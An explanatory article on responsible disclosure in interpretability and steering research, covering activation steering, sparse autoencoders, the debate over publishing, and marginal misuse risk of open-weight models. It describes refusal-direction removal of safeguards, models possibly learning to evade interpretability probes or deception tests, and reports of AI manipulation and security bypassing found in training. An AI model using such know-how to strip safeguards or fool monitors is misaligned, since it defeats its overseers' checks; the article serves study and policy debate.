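# Responsible disclosure in interpretability and steering research

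## What do interpretability and steering researchers have to disclose?

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, computes its outputs. Steering, one use of this research, changes a model's behavior by altering the numbers inside the model while it runs, without retraining it. Both are dual-use, meaning that the same research can serve beneficial and harmful ends. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), a paper on building steering tools, gives the simplest case in its ethics section: anyone can reverse the sign of an adjustment that makes a model safer, which may make the model less safe. Responsible disclosure concerns what researchers should do about this risk when they publish.

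### From text to activations

A language model computes with numbers. It first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer a component called attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the list for "bank" can come to reflect a river mentioned earlier in the sentence. A second component, the MLP, transforms the list at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, stress that both components add their results to the list that came in. Leaving out some technical detail, the list h after a given layer is:

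h(after) = h(before) + attention's output + MLP's output

After the last layer, the model turns the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, selects the next token and repeats the process. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Each layer adds to a running total, so a person with access to that total can add numbers to it too, and the later layers will process the sum like any other activations.

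That is all that basic steering does. Its formula is:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at a chosen layer and position. The steering vector v is a list of the same length that represents a direction of change, such as "more casual". The number α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α reverses its direction. The result, h', replaces h for the rest of the computation.

Goedecke's blog post *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again* describes a low-compute way to obtain the steering vector v. The method runs a model on the same hundred prompts twice, once unchanged and once with "respond tersely" added at the end. Subtracting the first set of activations from the second and averaging over the prompts gives a vector for terseness.

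This works when the researcher already knows what to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for finding out what is there. Activations mix many concepts together, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated ones. An SAE is a second, smaller network that splits the mixture into parts. Its encoder converts h into a much longer list z in which almost every entry is zero, and its decoder D tries to rebuild h from z. In the standard version, training minimizes:

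‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term grows when the rebuilt activations differ from the real ones. The second grows with the total size of the entries in z, so it drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance. Each entry of z is a feature. For each feature, the decoder holds a list of numbers as long as h, which can serve as a steering vector.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) explains that researchers do not tell an SAE which features to find, so they have to label each feature by reading the passages that activate it and working out what those passages share. One feature in that release, for example, responds to idioms such as "hit the nail on the head". Such a label is a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues warn that a feature can make sense to a human reader and still have no effect on what the model computes next. Steering is one way to check whether it has an effect.

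### A harmless example: formal and casual speech

In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) asked whether a model handles slang separately in each language or has something like a general notion of informal speech. They studied Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model with about nine billion parameters. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and change its trained parameters (weights).

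The authors gathered 8,621 labeled examples in English, Hebrew and Russian, built around words with both a literal and a slang sense. "Fire" is one: a city can have a fire, and a movie can be "straight fire". Because the word stays the same, a feature that separates the two uses has to respond to the context. They then took a ready-made SAE with 131,072 features and scored each feature i:

Δᵢ = P(feature i is active | slang) − P(feature i is active | literal)

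For each language, they listed the hundred features with the highest scores. At layer 20, ten features appeared on all three lists. When they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the average overlap was 0.74 features and the largest was seven, so chance is a poor explanation for the ten shared features. They averaged the ten features' decoder vectors and rescaled the result to length one to get v.

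With α at −150, the model continued "Yo, that party was..." fairly neutrally, with "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people". With α at 100, the continuation included "LIT last night!" The vector also worked in six languages that weren't used to build it, including Japanese, Thai and Amharic. The mean formality score in those six languages (0 is highly informal, 1 is highly formal) fell from 0.548 at the formal end of the α range to 0.245 at the casual end.

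Steering gave real but loose control over formality, whose correlation with α ranged from −0.33 in Georgian to −0.51 in Japanese. About a tenth of the steered completions slipped into another language, usually English, and text quality fell sharply beyond α = 100. The scores came from another AI model and correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.62).

Similar methods can steer more than tone. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) uses ready-made SAEs to push a multilingual model toward a chosen language, again without training.

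### Who can reach the activations

Adding αv requires access to the model's intermediate computation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts outsiders' access into three levels. Black-box access lets someone query a model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations, and white-box access gives full access to them.

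Users of an ordinary hosted chatbot are at the black-box level and see only text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says most outside evaluators are at the same level. A user can ask for a casual tone in the prompt but cannot apply the tone vector. Goedecke gives the example of GPT-5.5, for which only OpenAI could identify steering vectors or offer them to customers. He also doubts that customers miss much, since simple traits like verbosity are easier to ask for in the prompt than to steer.

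By contrast, anyone who runs an open-weight model such as Gemma 2 on their own machine can read and alter any of its activations. Large models need expensive hardware, but this is becoming less of an obstacle. The National Deep Inference Fabric's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* describes a US research service that lets people inspect and modify open models remotely, including one with 405 billion parameters. Goedecke reports that DwarfStar 4, a program for running the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash locally, has built-in steering.

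Some hosts do offer steering, on terms they choose:

- Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, lets visitors pick a feature and set its strength with a slider, as its help page, Neuronpedia's *Steering*, explains.
- The AI company Goodfire opened a steering interface for Meta's Llama 3 8B in September 2024. In Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the company reported filtering out a significant portion of the harmful features and invited safety researchers to write in for access to them. It has since retired the interface.
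- Anthropic tested a steering service that gave interested developers a subset of Claude's features, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future*. In return, developers had to share their projects and give feedback.

Anthropic holds Claude's weights, so customers can't use a feature it leaves out. Goodfire could remove a feature from its interface but not from Llama 3, because Meta had already released the weights. Someone with enough skill and computing power could train an SAE on the same model and look for the feature again.

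### What a study releases

A study can disclose a finding, a method, code, and artifacts such as data, SAEs, feature labels and steering vectors. The example of a developer who wants a casual-tone setting in an app that runs on Gemma 2 helps show how useful each is to a later user.

The developer learns from the finding alone that a few features govern informal speech across languages. That is enough to know the idea is worth trying, but nearly all the work remains. Knowing the method saves a good deal of trial and error. The developer learns how to score features, that layer 20 works, that Kialy and colleagues dropped layer 31 because it showed almost no relevant activity, and that α should stay below about 100. The developer would still need several thousand example sentences and a program to process them. The researchers have published their code and share the dataset on request.

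Artifacts can save far more work than this. Kialy and colleagues took their SAE from Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs, instead of training one. To produce the collection, Google DeepMind used about 15% as much computing power as it had used to train Gemma 2 9B, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, which it compares to a million copies of English Wikipedia. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the successor for the Gemma 3 models, involved about 110 petabytes of data and more than a trillion trained parameters. Training one SAE for one layer takes a small fraction of these totals, but few app developers would train even one to adjust a tone of voice. Labels save the next step, the search for the right feature. Neuronpedia lets anyone search more than 50 million features and vectors by description. A finished steering vector for the right model and layer saves almost all the work,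 since the developer only has to choose α and add the vector.

In practice these categories overlap. Kialy and colleagues print the index numbers of several slang features in their paper. One is feature 93521 at layer 20. When it is active, the word is slang about 97% of the time, although it is active on only 24% of slang. Anyone who downloads the same public SAE can use that number to extract the corresponding vector, so withholding a vector file does very little if the paper prints the feature's number.

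The value of an artifact also depends on how hard it is to make. Goedecke's terseness vector takes two hundred runs of a model, and he describes the method in two sentences, so anyone who has read them hardly needs the file. This affects the marginal risk of a publication, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on steering with SAEs, acknowledges that direct manipulation of open models could bring out dangerous capabilities, but considers the risk it adds insignificant compared with that of ordinary fine-tuning, the further training that anyone can already give an open-weight model.

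### Two meanings of "responsible disclosure"

In computer security, responsible disclosure means telling the maker of a flawed system before telling the public, so that the maker has time to fix it. The organized form of this practice is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. In AI research, "responsible disclosure" also covers the earlier and broader decision of what to publish, to whom, and on what terms.

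Barez and colleagues use "responsible disclosure" in both senses. They want researchers to weigh the potential harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviors, and to withhold those analyses when the harm warrants it. They also want anyone who has analyzed how a deployed model fails to work with its developer on a fix before going public. They do not argue for secrecy in general, since openness lets outsiders check and replicate results, and they do not think dual use justifies restricting interpretability research itself.

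The broader sense also appears in the checklists that authors fill in. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a checklist with an item on the "responsible release" of models or data that carry a high risk of misuse. The item suggests usage guidelines, access restrictions or safety filters, but does not mention notifying a developer. The authors marked it as not applicable, saying that their work introduces no such model or data.

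Kialy and colleagues exposed no flaw in Gemma 2, so they had nothing to report to Google, but they still had to decide how to share their code and dataset. Researchers who find a weakness in a particular model's safeguards have to decide both what to report to the developer and how to share their work. If the model is open-weight, the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

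Three concerns drive the debate over these decisions. The first is that understanding models better will speed up AI capabilities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that it could lead to more efficient architectures and better training procedures. The second is deliberate misuse. Barez and colleagues note that steering vectors can induce harmful behavior as easily as suppress it. The third is unintended harm in products. A vector that passed its tests may stop working or garble the output on unfamiliar inputs, without an error message to alert the company that installed it.

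## Could publishing interpretability research speed up AI capabilities more than safety?

One concern is that understanding models better will speed up AI capabilities, meaning what models can do and how cheaply. The fullest public discussion of this concern was in April 2023, when two AI safety researchers, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, opened it with an Alignment Forum post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* They asked whether findings from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's computation part by part, could advance capabilities faster than alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They gave no general answer, because they thought whether to publish a piece of work depends mainly on how much it helps alignment compared with how much it could help capabilities.

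### The argument of the post

Hobbhahn and Chan's case for publishing is that alignment is difficult, and if solving it takes many people building on each other's results, keeping results private slows progress. Newcomers suffer most, since they rarely see documents shared only within small groups. Publishing also attracts academics, who need publications for their careers. And researchers take more care with results they expect strangers to read. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore thought publishing was good as long as it doesn't advance capabilities more than alignment, though they admitted that this is often hard to predict.

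They saw several ways that interpretability research could advance capabilities. An attempt to make a network more interpretable might accidentally make it more capable, though they knew of no case of this. A finding might give other researchers the idea for a better design, and they knew of two papers where this had happened. Interpretability tools might also speed up ordinary development, because a developer who could reliably check whether a network had learned a concept would need fewer rounds of fine-tuning to teach it.

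Two papers are not many, and Hobbhahn and Chan noted that most advances in AI had come from broad ideas and trial and error. This only partly reassured them, because they expected a tool's value for capabilities to grow with its value for alignment. If so, the lack of harm so far might only mean that the tools were still poor.

Hobbhahn and Chan also argued that a few publishing decisions account for most of the impact. Their example was superposition, in which networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap. A breakthrough there could make models far easier to read, but it could also lead to designs that need a tenth of the computing power. If one interpretability paper in a hundred leads to a large jump in capabilities and the rest lead to none, a group that publishes twenty papers has about an 82% chance of seeing no harm (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), and would learn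 very little from that about the risk of its next paper. The benefits may be just as concentrated, and Hobbhahn and Chan conceded that this makes the argument hard to apply. It still favors caution, because nobody can take back a published idea.

Publication could also hurt safety without making any model more capable. If researchers publish their best tests for deception, developers may train models against those tests, and the models may then pass them while still deceiving people in ways nobody thought to test. Future models may also be trained on text that describes the tests.

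The post's recommendation was differential publishing, which means choosing how widely to share each result according to its likely benefits and harms. It set out four levels of audience, from the smallest to the largest:

1. A private document goes to a small circle of people whom the authors trust to keep it confidential.
2. A post on the Alignment Forum or its sister site LessWrong is public, but an unusually large share of its readers care about alignment.
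3. A paper on a public preprint server reaches academics, who seldom count blog posts as research.
4. A paper at a leading conference has the widest and most mixed readership.

The levels are rough, since a forum post can go viral. Hobbhahn and Chan would start at the first level for work with high capabilities potential and publish the rest widely. They rated foundational insights as the riskiest because these can change how developers design or train models. They thought methods that only detect something inside a model were safer, and that one more example of a known kind of mechanism was very safe. They told beginners without a mentor not to worry much and advised anyone unsure to ask a senior colleague. The AI safety organizations Conjecture and Apollo Research have written internal policies for these decisions.

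### Where the respondents disagreed

Hobbhahn and Chan published replies from several colleagues. Nearly all of those who discussed interpretability's past effects thought it had so far done little for capabilities. The colleagues disagreed more about its future effects.

A respondent who signed only as Richard wanted to publish almost all of it. He considered the risk such a low priority that he thought objections probably came from a feeling that one must never contribute to harm, and he doubted that a new rule of that kind suits such a complex decision. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher now at Google DeepMind, reached a similar position for different reasons. He argued that interpretability seems crucial to alignment, but that the field is not yet good at it and will only get good by becoming large. That means including academics who are excited about capabilities, so he thought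 "do no harm" was too high a standard. Nanda would still ask whether a result directly helps a capabilities researcher without improving anyone's understanding of models. He would not try to trace indirect effects, because he thought they were too hard to predict and that trying would likely paralyze people.

Nanda also thought that choosing what to study matters more than choosing what to publish, and that research too harmful to publish was probably not worth doing. Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, centered his reply on this point. He argued that secret work can still leak or inspire copies, so a researcher who expects to hide a result should often pick a different project. If risky work does go ahead, Casper wanted it done by people who would not profit from it. He added that many interpretability techniques make networks perform slightly worse, so researchers can be especially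 confident about publishing them.

Lucius, who also gave only a first name, thought the field had been harmless so far because it was "really bad" at its job. He thought alignment requires understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, as ordinary code, that performs about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Someone who understood models that well would very likely also see how to build much better ones, because developers had found the existing designs largely by guesswork. A commenter compared this to physics, where no one could have developed the part of quantum mechanics that leads to reactors without the part that leads to bombs. If that is right, researchers can separate safe results from dangerous ones only while none of the results matter much.

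Nate Soares, a longtime advocate of caution about AI, said that with "magic coordination powers" he would create a large interpretability community whose members share results freely with each other, keep them from everyone else and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. His own post from the same spring, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, is more moderate. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and he accepted that closing it would slow its growth. But he expected that a field good enough to make a strategic difference would find serious capability improvements before it made anyone safer, and would have to go private before then. He also thought it much more important to stop the open publication of research aimed directly at capabilities.

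Nanda and Soares could therefore agree about almost every paper that existed in 2023. They disagree about whether researchers will recognize the dangerous stage before their own publications bring the field to it. Soares's plan depends on a warning that comes early enough, and Hobbhahn and Chan's argument about rare, large effects is a reason to doubt that it will.

### What secrecy would cost

A commenter on Soares's post, 1a3orn, argued that people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they picture interpretability as a search for one great insight, which a small group might find in private. Interpretability also includes tools, 1a3orn argued, and "technology becomes good because it is used". The example was PyTorch, free software for building neural networks, which thousands of people improved by complaining, fixing bugs and adding options. An interpretability tool for everyone who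 uses PyTorch would have to improve in the same way, and a closed group would not have enough users. 1a3orn expected open tools to increase capabilities too, but thought a world in which capabilities arrive six months sooner and everyone can look inside their models seemed better than a slower world without the tools.

The formality study, which used ready-made SAEs from Google DeepMind, is a small example of such reuse. The research institute Ai2 described a larger one in September 2026. Ai2's materials for post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behavior, are fully open. Goodfire used them to trace unwanted behavior back to individual training examples, then tested fixes that kept the broader capability gains. Outsiders could not have done this with a model whose developer kept the training data private.

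Keeping research closed is also difficult in practice. James Payor favored sharing results within a trusted cluster, but when asked how this would work beyond a single organization, he could suggest only keeping results inside one research group. That would leave out independent researchers. Lucius also noted that the field lacked agreements and secure channels for sharing results between organizations.

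Commenters also drew opposite conclusions from the fact that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability. One thought it favors publishing, since a paper makes a real difference to a small field and hardly any to a large one. Another, replying to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 post on the same question, thought it favors secrecy because an advance that can serve either purpose will mostly serve the one that is easier and has more people working on it. The best answer to this argument came from a third commenter, who said that if there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add nothing, while a first workable approach to alignment could be very valuable. That commenter didn't know which conclusion the real data support, and the number of people in each field isn't enough to settle the question.

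### Designs that drew on interpretability

The clearest test case is H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos), a model design from December 2022. The standard design, the transformer, uses attention to compare each token with the others, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation for attention. H3 instead relies mostly on a state space model, which keeps a running summary of the text and so handles long passages better. Earlier state space models were poor at recall tasks, such as answering 4 when given the pairs "A 4, B 7" and then the letter A.

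Interpretability researchers at Anthropic had already found induction heads in transformers. These are parts of the attention mechanism that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* reports that the H3 researchers used this work to sketch how attention solves the recall task. The researchers behind Hyena, a follow-up design, also credited research on the inner workings of transformers.

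The case study's author doubted that either design would speed up progress toward advanced AI by much, but took the danger of publishing more seriously because of them. Chan was less persuaded, replying that researchers had credited interpretability with earlier advances, but that as far as he knew none had lasted as models grew. He added that this was weak evidence that publishing is safe, because few advances of any kind last and a single one that did could matter a lot.

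Mamba, a later design in the same family, matched transformers in how much it learned from a given amount of computing power and generated text much more efficiently. The Mamba paper again cited the induction heads work. Chan now called this line of research the strongest argument that interpretability has concrete effects on capabilities, and said that his and Nanda's earlier reassurance about frontier models, the most capable ones, felt substantially weaker. He still gave interpretability only a small share of the credit, since researchers had long tested designs on toy tasks. Mamba's summary also has a fixed size, so it can't copy an arbitrarily long passage as a transformer can.

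Stanford researcher Christopher Potts, who defends the field, gave other examples in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), in response to the complaint that interpretability leads to no improvements. He pointed to a 2013 method for explaining image classifiers that its inventors used to build a record-setting classifier. He also cited register tokens, extra input slots that improved image models after researchers noticed odd patterns in the models' internals. In his account, many fundamental improvements also came from long study of attention, including its tendency to focus on tokens that carry little meaning, and from the study of how transformers represent word order, which helped make today's very long inputs possible.

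Hobbhahn and Chan's list of two was much too short if all of these cases count, but Potts uses a broad definition. It includes informal analysis guided by intuition and experiment, which any good engineer does when a model doesn't work as expected. A publication norm for interpretability papers would not have affected most of this work. On a narrow definition, there are fewer well-documented cases, and H3, Hyena and Mamba can all be traced to one paper on induction heads. This fits the claim that a few publications have most of the effect, but a handful of cases can't establish it.

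The idea that interpretability can help developers improve models has also gained support. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical uses of interpretability, describes studies that made models faster by removing redundant layers, with little loss of quality. Another study amplified features linked to reflection, which produced longer answers and better reasoning. Another improved translation training by updating only the neurons most relevant to a pair of languages. These are research results, and because the survey covers successes, it doesn't show how often such methods work. Still, each study used knowledge of a model's internals to make the model better or faster, which Hobbhahn and Chan had described mostly as a possibility.

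### Interpretability inside training

By 2026, companies were using interpretability during training as well as on finished models. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activations that correspond to character traits, such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. Anthropic uses these patterns to track how a model's character shifts during training, prevent unwanted shifts and find the training data that would cause them. The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors like sycophancy* compares one technique to a vaccine. Adding a controlled amount of an "evil" vector during training makes the model less likely to absorb that trait from bad data.

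Goodfire wants to go further and control what a model learns from each example. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, proposes splitting the training update into labeled parts, so that a developer could choose which to keep. If a model trains on a text that does arithmetic in the voice of a pirate, ordinary training teaches it both arithmetic and pirate talk. With McGrath's method, the developer could keep the arithmetic and drop the pirate talk. He expects the same approach to let models learn from less data and to make training itself better aligned. One technique would then improve both capabilities and safety, which is very close to what Lucius predicted.

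Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* reports a more modest first demonstration, an experiment on hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact) in Google's open-weight Gemma 3 12B. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to spot likely hallucinations and grade the model's attempts to correct or retract them. They then used the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns high scores. About 360 training steps cost roughly $2,500. The same money would have bought three to five steps if another AI model had checked facts by web search instead.

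The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations on 999 test prompts and did no worse on standard benchmarks. About 35 percentage points of this reduction came from correcting errors early in an answer, which kept later claims from building on them. Another 12.5 points came from fixing individual errors, and only about 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Without corrections inside the answer, the reduction was 31%, about what the untrained model achieved with the probes and corrections alone.

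A model that makes fewer false claims is both more honest and a better product, so it is hard to say whether this is a gain for safety or for capabilities. Nanda wrote in 2023 that using interpretability to make models more steerable would probably help both and was worth doing anyway. Much of the work in this area has both kinds of benefit, so it is often unclear which side gains more, even when the results are clear.

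The experiment is also relevant to the concern that training against a safety test can make the test useless, because a model might learn to score well on a probe by rearranging its activations. Goodfire ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could raise its score only by writing different text. Afterward, the probes still worked on the trained model. This is encouraging evidence, but only about one behavior in one mid-sized model. McGrath proposes using some interpretability tools for training and reserving others for testing, but he notes that the most successful tools share assumptions, so a model that evades one might evade several.

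Hobbhahn and Chan rated detection methods such as probes among the safer things to publish, because such methods seldom had major implications. Three years later, Goodfire built a probe into training. No harm followed, but the type of method turned out to be a poor guide to how people would later use it.

Goodfire also does this commercially. In *Build AI models the way you write software*, it offers Silico, a platform for debugging and training models with interpretability tools. In *Understand and debug your AI model*, it claims that a model given feedback from its own internals produced about 30% more viable candidate materials. Leonard Bereska, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, was more impressed by the tool than by the ambition, and in *This startup's new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs* he describes it as "adding precision to the alchemy".

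According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's leaders agree that their training techniques are immature and probably should not be used in frontier models yet. McGrath has said he would want the conflict between training and testing solved first, and that leading AI companies were unlikely to become major customers. A critic answered that those companies were more likely to buy Goodfire. Later in 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered doing so. The talks took place while OpenAI's staff were investigating how its AI had caused security breaches, so they show demand for understanding misbehavior at least as much as for better training.

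### How the 2023 predictions have fared

No one has shown that a published interpretability result advanced frontier capabilities more than it helped safety, which is the harm the most cautious respondents feared. This supports Richard and Nanda's default for ordinary papers, but less than it seems to, because developers rarely disclose what goes into their best models. A published idea could have saved a company months of work without anyone outside knowing.

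The safety benefits have become easier to see. In August 2025, Potts could not name a real success. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering to its users, people found the problem by watching its behavior, and as far as was publicly known, interpretability played no part in the fix. By 2026, Anthropic had an automated system that flagged training transcripts with unusually strong activity in certain features, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the company's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. The system turned up episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to catch misaligned behavior in training and deployment, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

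These successes are better evidence for doing interpretability research than for publishing it. Anthropic's team has access to Claude's activations and could do much of this work without disclosing its methods. The evidence for publishing comes from cases where outsiders did something that insiders had not, such as Goodfire's work on Ai2's open models.

Lucius's prediction is harder to judge. Benefits and risks do seem to rise together at the current level of understanding, since the same probes and features help with honesty, efficiency and control. But his larger claim was about a much deeper understanding than the field has reached. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering toward solving practical problems directly. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic.

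Some researchers think the deeper goal is closer than it appears. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the apparent tangle inside networks. For instance, a neuron that responds to both cars and cats turned out to respond to a V shape they share. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Potts considered this little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put current understanding of top models at less than 0.01% of their workings. If Hilton is even roughly right, we can infer little from three quiet years about what a real breakthrough would do.

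Soares's proposal therefore hasn't had a real test, and it has become harder to carry out. Some of the leading interpretability teams now work inside Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which also build frontier models, so a closed community of the kind Soares had in mind would have to keep secrets from its members' employers. If those teams just stopped publishing, academics and small safety groups would lose access at once, while capabilities researchers at the same companies could still ask to see the results.

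## How much does publication add to misuse when the weights are already open?

The second concern is deliberate misuse. Published work has shown that changing a model's internals can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can make such changes. But some people could have weakened the model's safeguards without the published work, so the harm of a publication depends on how much it adds to what they could already do.

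### A worked example of marginal risk

The harm that a publication adds is its marginal risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines the term more broadly, as the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline. For a paper, the obvious baseline is that its authors keep the result to themselves and everyone else carries on as before.

Suppose that 1,000 people want to misuse a certain open-weight model. (Every number in this example is invented.) Of these, 60 can already get past its safeguards. A paper with a new technique raises the number to 65, because few people have the skill to turn a paper into working code. A free tool that does the work automatically raises it to 400. If everyone who succeeds causes the same harm on average, then:

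marginal risk = (people able after − people able before) × harm per person

The paper adds 5 people and the tool adds 340. The harm per person depends on what the model can help with. Suppose it is 1 unit for a weak model that can write abuse and little else, and 100 units for a strong model that can help someone break into a company's network.

| Source of harm | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
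| The 60 people who were already able | 60 | 6,000 |
| Added by the paper | 5 | 500 |
| Added by the tool | 340 | 34,000 |

The paper does more harm with the strong model (500) than the tool does with the weak one (340). So a correct judgment that a release was nearly harmless applies only to models of similar ability. The first row also grows a hundredfold without any published research. The strong model's developer adds 5,940 units by releasing its weights, about twelve times what the paper adds.

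The example leaves out several things that could change the answer. The 60 people who managed without help may be more determined than the rest. If the newcomers each cause only a tenth as much harm, the tool adds 3,400 units with the strong model instead of 34,000. Also, if another group would have published the same result a year later, the paper is responsible only for the extra harm in that year.

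A paper can also lead somebody to build a tool. If this paper makes that 10 percentage points more likely, it adds 5 + 0.1 × 335 = 38.5 people on average, and most of its risk comes from what other people do with it. An author who counts only the readers who could apply the technique themselves would miss most of the risk.

### The choice of baseline

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that AI developers measure a new model's marginal risk against different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own last model, or a competitor's. If the baseline moves up with every release, total risk can keep rising while each step looks small, which the paper calls a "boiling frog" dynamic. In the example, twenty papers that add five people each would raise the number from 60 to 160, though each paper's authors could truthfully say that it added very little.

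*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to this reasoning for open-weight models. A company can withdraw a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous but not published weights, so judging each open release only against earlier ones would be "a slippery slope". The same concern applies to papers and tools, which also can't be withdrawn once published. But measuring against a fixed baseline would attribute to a 2026 paper misuse that a 2025 tool had already made easy. Authors can reasonably judge their own paper against the current baseline, as long as someone else tracks the cumulative risk.

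Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

1. Specify the threat: who would do what, and how.
2. Analyze the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyze the defenses that already exist.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk.
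5. Analyze how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When Kapoor and Bommasani applied the framework to threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found that existing research was insufficient to estimate the marginal risk, and that people who disagreed had often worked on different steps with different assumptions. The dispute about interpretability has the same problem, since people who consider publication harmless usually point to the second step, while people who worry about it usually point to the fourth and fifth.

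### The case that publication adds little

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied how chat models refuse harmful requests. They justified publishing mainly by arguing that people already knew other ways to remove the safeguards of open models. They acknowledged that their method was simpler than earlier ones and lowered the bar "marginally", but believed that it did not "substantially alter the risk profile" of releasing weights. They also thought that policymakers and researchers needed to know how fragile current safeguards are. Neel Nanda, who supervised the work, had argued a year earlier that "do no harm" was too high a standard for the field.

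This argument is reasonable, and *Steering LLMs?* makes nearly the same one about SAEs. Its weakness is that the existence of another method shows that some people could already get past the safeguards, but is little evidence of how many. In the example, 60 people already can, yet the tool still adds 340. Arditi and colleagues also based part of their case on the models of the time, whose misuse risk they described as possibly "relatively low", and they warned that the risk could soon become significant.

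Some later papers address this question less fully. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges in its ethics statement that others could misuse its techniques, and says it reduced this risk by concentrating on analysis, using established safety benchmarks and stressing that this kind of control is brittle. These are good research habits, but they hardly change what a reader could do with the results, and the statement doesn't estimate what the paper adds to earlier work.

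Weak safeguards are another reason to expect a small effect, since a paper can't do much to weaken safeguards that barely work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks and found that their safeguards were mostly no obstacle (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the same with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which attempted offensive hacking operations with its safeguards in place (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

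Safeguards are more effective in some other areas. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot benchmark by the organization Tech Against Terrorism, which sent requests for help with terrorism to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Overall, 57% of the responses were full refusals. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security. Two of the models, whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, complied with 89% and 100% of requests. These figures are rough because the benchmark included only two modified models and asked one question per conversation. They suggest that removing safeguards makes much more difference where the safeguards work, as with explosives, than where they don't.

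The other main argument is that the underlying model's capabilities limit the harm. Goodfire made this argument in December 2024, after training SAEs on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) wrote that they did not believe openly releasing SAEs for the leading open models of the time would meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons or persuasion, because the base model did not seem capable enough. They gave no test results to support this judgment. Goodfire still removed harmful features from the version it hosted, and promised to track the risks and develop safety evaluations as its work grew.

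*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) offers some evidence that steering changes a model's tendencies without giving it expertise. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller Meta model, toward 50 behaviors and compared the results with asking the same model for each behavior in the prompt. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 100. Steering did slightly better than prompting for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9), but far worse for imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie, which require knowledge (51.4 against 89.1). Steered answers were also more often off topic, with an average relevance score of 44.0, compared with about 80 for prompting.

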